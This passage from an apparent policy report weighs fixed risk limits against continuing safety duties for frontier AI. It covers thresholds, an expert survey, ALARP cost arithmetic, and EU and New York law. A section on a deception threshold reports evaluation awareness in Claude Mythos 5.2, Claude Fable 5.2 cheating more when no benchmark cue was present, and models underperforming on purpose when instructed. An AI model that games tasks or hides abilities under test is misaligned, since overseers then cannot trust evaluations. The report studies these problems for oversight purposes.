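If the test requires only a low average, a developer can pass by luck with a small study. Under the second test, a small study makes passing harder, so the developer has a reason to pay for a better one. The Berkeley recommendations favor erring on the side of safety, which fits the second test, but they do not require it. The result also depends on the limit. At the recommendations' own figure of 25 points, the original study would pass both tests.

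### Bright lines or warnings?

Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and think no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. But they "do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes", and they write that crossing some thresholds should lead to more risk management instead of an immediate halt.

The margin of safety explains part of this. A pandemic is an intolerable outcome, while a 25-point uplift is a warning that one has become more likely. Because the threshold comes before the disaster, a model can cross it without anything intolerable having happened. As risks approach the intolerable level, the Berkeley recommendations call for regulators to give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits. But this rules out only the disaster absolutely, and leaves the limit on uplift, which a company can measure, open to negotiation.

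The recommendations' wording is also confusing. A footnote describes substantial increases as a "critical" level of risk, distinctly lower than an intolerable one, but the main text sets the intolerable-risk threshold at about the substantial level.

The deception threshold comes closest to a bright line, since the authors have "high confidence" that no model should be allowed to cross it. They would also accept strict CBRN thresholds that stop development or deployment, if evaluators have good enough measurements. For misinformation, they prefer restrictions on use. They do not assign a response to each of the eight categories, so a company that crossed the jobs threshold, for example, would not know whether it had to stop.

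The softer thresholds are not a version of ALARP either. Raman and colleagues ask for "adequate" investment in safety as capabilities grow, but they have no equivalent of the gross disproportion test for deciding how much is enough. A regulator adopting their thresholds would have to decide in each case whether a developer that crosses one must stop or do more on safety, and how much more.

### What the expert survey found

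Raman and colleagues support thresholds set by outsiders by citing a survey from Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They report that 51–78 per cent of experts agreed that third parties needed to set the thresholds, and that almost 97 per cent thought an immediate halt was "certainly technically feasible". The original results are weaker than they report.

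Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures, including a package in which a third party sets the thresholds and companies prepare to halt immediately after a breach. Between 51 and 78 per cent agreed, depending on the kind of harm, that this package would effectively reduce risk. The experts did not compare it with thresholds that companies set themselves. Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw the companies. They also warn that experts who agreed a measure would be effective did not necessarily endorse it.

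The 97 per cent is the share of respondents who did not mark the measure "not feasible", an option for cases where the science or technology was too immature. Only about two of the 76 respondents chose that option, which is some evidence that halting is possible, but the others were not necessarily certain that it is. Industry, which would have to do the halting, made up 17 per cent of the experts invited but only 8 per cent of those who answered. The survey does support shortlisting outside thresholds, since more than 40 per cent of respondents included them among their ten preferred measures.

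### Testing the deception threshold

A model that deceives its evaluators could undermine every other threshold, for example by hiding its knowledge of biological weapons until after release. Because methods for detecting deception directly are immature, Raman and colleagues suggest measuring, for now, how accurately the model can tell a test from real use. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. If the model reaches 60 per cent, they suggest that the developer stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence of alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended.

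The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported that, in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This figure covers only tests, so it is not an accuracy score. Suppose evaluators used equal numbers of tests and real sessions, and counted every suspicion as a verdict. If the model also suspected a test in 96 per cent of real sessions, its overall accuracy would be 50 per cent. If it suspected a test in 20 per cent of them, its accuracy would be (96 + 80) ÷ 2 = 88 per cent. Its accuracy would be below 60 per cent only if it suspected a test in more than 76 per cent of real sessions. That seems unlikely, so the model may well have crossed the provisional line, although considering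 that a session might be a test is weaker than concluding that it is one.

Crossing that line would still not show deception, because a model can suspect that it is being tested and behave exactly as it would otherwise. The blogger cheema (2026) makes this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and reports that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the choices might have been better, worse or merely different.

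A small experiment on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, comes closer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs of a task that offered a tempting shortcut, but in only 7 per cent when a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the second condition would have badly underestimated the cheating. The author calls the work very tentative, and the added line may simply have reminded the model to follow the rules.

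The Berkeley threshold also concerns what a model can do, whether or not it does it unprompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reports that models could already sometimes underperform on purpose when testers told them to. AISI had no evidence at that point of models doing so spontaneously. Read literally, the threshold could therefore cover a model that has never tried to deceive anyone, if its underperformance when instructed were substantial and persistent enough.

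Convincing evidence of a breach would start with pairs of tasks that are identical except that one shows signs of being a test. The model would have to perform worse, or behave better, when it believed evaluators were watching. Evaluators would also have to show that the model had been hiding an ability, perhaps by drawing it out with fine-tuning, and that its answers had misled them about it. The pattern would have to persist across many tasks and after attempts to correct it. Evidence from inside the model could help separate deception from ordinary error, but Raman and colleagues consider the available techniques too immature to rely on.

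Ruling out a breach is harder. The authors acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model could answer at random whenever evaluators asked whether it was being tested, and so score 50 per cent regardless of how much it knew. The exception for strong evidence of alignment has a similar weakness, because much of that evidence comes from tests that the model may recognise.

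## Whether fixed limits or a continuing duty suits frontier AI better

If evaluators cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator might do better to drop the threshold and require developers to keep making their models safer. British nuclear regulation combines thresholds with a continuing duty to improve safety, while AI companies have mostly promised only thresholds.

### What a limit is for

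The simplest argument for fixed limits is that a company can set them before it has a finished model. Once it has spent heavily on a model and wants to release it, its managers have a strong incentive to decide that any risk their staff have found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that this decision is harder to justify if the company has already settled how much risk it will accept.

They admit that a company that cannot change its limit can still choose assumptions that put the model's estimated risk just under it. One remedy they suggest is to ask different assessors about separate steps in a biological attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, instead of asking each assessor how far the model raises the overall risk. This makes the total harder to manipulate. Regulators could also produce their own estimates, though they would need a lot of expertise.

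Companies currently seldom give outsiders a total risk figure to check. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five company frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much residual risk (the risk left after safety measures) the company would accept, as anyone can confirm by reading the frameworks. Collman, Rogero and Brewer suspect that companies avoid the calculation because an honest answer would make further development look reckless. That is a guess about motives, from people who already believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster.

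Limits also give risk estimates consequences. Without a limit, a company can commission a careful assessment, publish it and release the model anyway. But the estimates are poor, partly because there are too few past accidents to learn from and partly because the relevant knowledge is split. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to attack. Collman and colleagues reply that a company should publish a number even if it is a guess, because other people can then criticise it. This is a good argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for basing release decisions on them, since an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 cannot show that a model's risk is below a limit of 1 in a million.

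Some supporters of limits also think that certain harms are too bad to trade against any benefit, as the Berkeley researchers do when they call intolerable risks "absolute". But no hazardous industry runs at zero risk, so even a strict limit reflects an earlier trade-off. Regulators have made very different trade-offs. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a likelihood above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter, and the differences between the activities probably don't explain the whole gap.

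Most AI companies' limits are capability thresholds, which do not reflect who might misuse a model. Ziosi and colleagues add that such thresholds are poorly suited to harms that performance tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. Tests also show only the least a model can do, since users may later get more out of it. A company can therefore stay within a capability limit and still run a risk it would call intolerable, or hold back a model that nobody would have misused.

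Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. If a model crossed one, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The company would also use expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, such as backups for parts that might fail, when deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds.

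This is sensible while the estimates are so unreliable, but it gives back some of the discretion the limit was supposed to remove. In one example, a company's estimates suggest that a capability threshold is too lax, but the company keeps it because the capability is very useful or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company in a hurry will easily find such reasons, so the arrangement is much more convincing if a regulator holds the veto.

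Even with perfect estimates, a company that meets a fixed limit has no reason to reduce risk further. *On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (Aven and Vinnem, 2005) describes upper limits that Norway's offshore oil industry had used for more than 20 years, in the common belief that risk analysis made no sense without them. By then specialists were debating whether the limits were suitable. Critics say they lead analysts to look for proof that a design passes instead of looking for a better design. ALARP applied in Norway too, but the limits had a more active role in assessments there than in Britain. This suggests that adding a duty to a limit may change little if everybody still focuses on meeting the limit, though it doesn't show that Norwegian platforms were less safe.

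### What a duty adds

Under a continuing duty, the developer has to keep looking for ways to reduce risk even when it is already below the limit. Suppose a safeguard would avert harm worth £2 million and the disproportion factor is 3, so the developer must pay up to £6 million for it. If the safeguard costs £50 million this year, the developer may leave it out, but must install it next year if the price falls to £5 million, even if the model's risk was never near a limit.

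ALARP differs from a fixed limit mainly because it requires more safety as safeguards get better or cheaper, while a limit stays where it is until somebody changes it. Both set a goal and leave the method to the company. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how British nuclear regulators moved to setting goals after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. They reasoned that detailed rules would lag behind a fast-changing industry, and that operators were best placed to work out how to meet a goal. This reasoning supports a risk threshold as much as it supports a continuing duty.

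Operators in these industries usually defend their choices in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that they can become mere paperwork, a problem that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Sixty years of use counts somewhat in favour of safety cases, but critics point out that there is little robust evidence that they work as a method of regulation.

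Critics often complain that ALARP is vague, and say this leads to excessive caution and stifles innovation. European experience with medical devices suggests that stricter wording can make the vagueness worse. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how device makers were required to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2010 the European Commission objected to a technical standard that treated this as equivalent to ALARP, and a revised version then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported being unsure when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to put the cost analysis in a separate document, so firms still considered cost, but where the regulator would not see it.

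The weight ALARP gives to cost is a more serious problem for AI. If AI companies could count lost profit as a cost, as British operators can, a safeguard that is cheap to build but slow to test might look disproportionate, because a few weeks' delay could cost a leading company an enormous sum. Ziosi and colleagues also think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many harms have no price. One alternative they mention is robust decision-making, which planners use for climate risks. It tests each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one best estimate, but it is largely untested for frontier AI.

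British inspectors mostly avoid ALARP's cost-benefit calculations by asking whether an operator follows good practice. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of the established regulations and standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements.

An inspector could start by asking each company to match the best existing practice, which would have improved even the strongest framework in the December 2025 assessment. But if the largest companies set the standard, a duty to follow good practice weakens whenever they accept more risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, so as not to lose out to OpenAI.

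### Can any cost be disproportionate to a catastrophe?

Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They say ALARP eases this problem because a developer may deploy the system once further safety measures would be grossly disproportionate.

This works only if the severity is finite. If it is infinite, even a tiny cut in the probability brings an infinite benefit, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever and could never release the model. ALARP can lead to a different result only if someone first puts a finite value on the catastrophe, which removes the infinity before ALARP is applied.

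In this invented case, a catastrophe would kill 100 million people and the regulator values each death at £2 million, so the total loss is £200 trillion. A safeguard's benefit is this loss multiplied by how much the safeguard reduces the probability of the catastrophe. The last column uses a disproportion factor of 10, the highest rule of thumb from the Sizewell B inquiry.

| Cut in probability | Expected deaths averted | Benefit | Most the developer must pay |
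|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | £20 billion | £200 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | £200 million | £2 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | £20 million | £200 million |

A safeguard costing £1 billion is compulsory in the first two rows and optional in the last. Nobody can currently say with confidence which row a real frontier AI safeguard belongs in.

Better testing would be of limited help, because trials measure the proportional reduction in risk, while calculating the value of that reduction also requires the absolute risk. If trials showed convincingly that a safeguard halves the risk, the reduction would be worth £20 billion from a starting risk of 2 in 10,000, but only £20 million from 2 in 10 million. The need to know the absolute risk is also what makes limits hard to apply.

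Fraser and Bello y Villarino think ALARP suits AI's "fat tail" of unlikely but very grave harms, because regulators can demand a higher disproportion factor where the risk is greater. That would help, but even a factor of 10 matters much less here than the thousandfold spread in the first column.

The burden of proof may matter more than the factor. The burden falls on the operator, so a developer who could not rule out the first row would have to install the £1 billion safeguard. A regulator could make a limit just as cautious by requiring the upper end of the risk estimate to fall below it. In both cases, it is difficult to know when to stop adding safeguards, because for almost any proposed safeguard, it is hard to prove that it would not cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000.

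### Who sets the level, and against what baseline?

Under both rules, somebody has to choose the numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a choice that belongs to democratic institutions. They contrast this with the position of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and that society's decision-makers should decide which ones were acceptable.

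Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, say that company frameworks promise to prevent a "catastrophe" without defining or quantifying it, while talk of an arms race with China makes weaker safety thresholds seem acceptable. Their paper is mainly about military AI, and they argue that thresholds are weakening but don't measure by how much. They also dismiss existential risk as speculative, which puts them at the opposite end of the debate from Collman and colleagues. Yet both groups complain that companies have not said how much risk they are prepared to impose on everyone else. This shared complaint is harder to attribute to an agenda because the two groups agree on so little else.

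Norwegian oil companies also write their own acceptance criteria for major accidents, because the petroleum regulations require them to. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012) argues that the authorities should set these criteria instead. The argument applies at least as strongly to AI. A company collects the profit from releasing a model but would bear only a small part of the damage if the model helped cause a pandemic, so it will tend to accept more risk than the public would.

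Whoever sets the level must also choose the baseline for measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds. Comparing each model with the previous one lets total risk rise unnoticed, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. They think it may get worse when companies benchmark themselves against competitors. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies include in the baseline the models they expect rivals to release, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

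ALARP has this problem too. It weighs a safeguard's cost against the harm the safeguard prevents, and one company's safeguard prevents very little harm if attackers can switch to a rival's unprotected model. Every company could then show that the safeguard was not worth its cost, even if it would be well worth the cost for all of them to adopt it together.

A fixed baseline would stop the drift, but the risks allowed under separate limits would still add up. US rocket launch regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. AI companies tend to judge each type of risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find that their frameworks often have no stated method for combining them. No one adds up the risks from different companies either. If ten developers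 each kept exactly to a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe in a given year would be about 1 in 1,000, assuming the risks were independent. No developer can control that total alone, so a public authority would have to set a limit on it.

### Limits and duties in European and New York law

The EU's AI Act combines a limit with a duty to reduce risk, but these provisions were written for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, not for frontier models specifically. Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard and from the system overall "is judged to be acceptable". The Commission's original draft also required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase that had caused trouble with medical devices.

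Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while the EU institutions were still negotiating, called that wording unworkable because a developer can always add one more safety measure. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness. In negligence cases, courts judge reasonableness by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against a precaution's cost and its effect on the activity's usefulness. Lower speed limits prevent crashes, for example, but the law doesn't make everyone drive at five kilometres an hour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would still reject a system whose risks remained intolerable relative to its benefits after its developer had done everything feasible. Their position is close to the British combination, and they suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" between the two drafts.

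The final Act uses the Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible", which does not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the phrase would be practicable only if read together with the Parliament's other references to reasonableness. They also doubted whether technical standards bodies, which consist largely of industry insiders, had the legitimacy to decide which risks to human rights are acceptable. They wanted regulators and the people affected to have a say.

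The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant to frontier models. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a company sets acceptance criteria, compares its risk estimates with them and leaves a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, abilities that the tests missed and users who get round the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company should add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. It must also give its reasons for releasing a model.

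The safety margin improves on the Seoul promises, although Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often omit it. The Code also lets a company express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate", so the comparison may be loose. Ziosi and colleagues note that a company in other safety-critical industries often has to show before release that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further. The acceptance test they describe in the Code requires only that the risk be acceptable.

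New York came close to setting a legal limit on release. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The limit was not numerical, and a court would probably have had to do the kind of weighing that Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed still required developers to put in place safeguards against such risk before deployment, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

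The ban was among the provisions dropped in negotiations with Hochul, who signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amended Act mainly concerns transparency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to prepare a frontier AI framework, review it at least once a year and set up procedures for reporting critical safety incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that large developers must also send a new state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office may therefore learn that a developer considers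 the risk high, but the amendments removed the rule that would have barred the developer from releasing the model.
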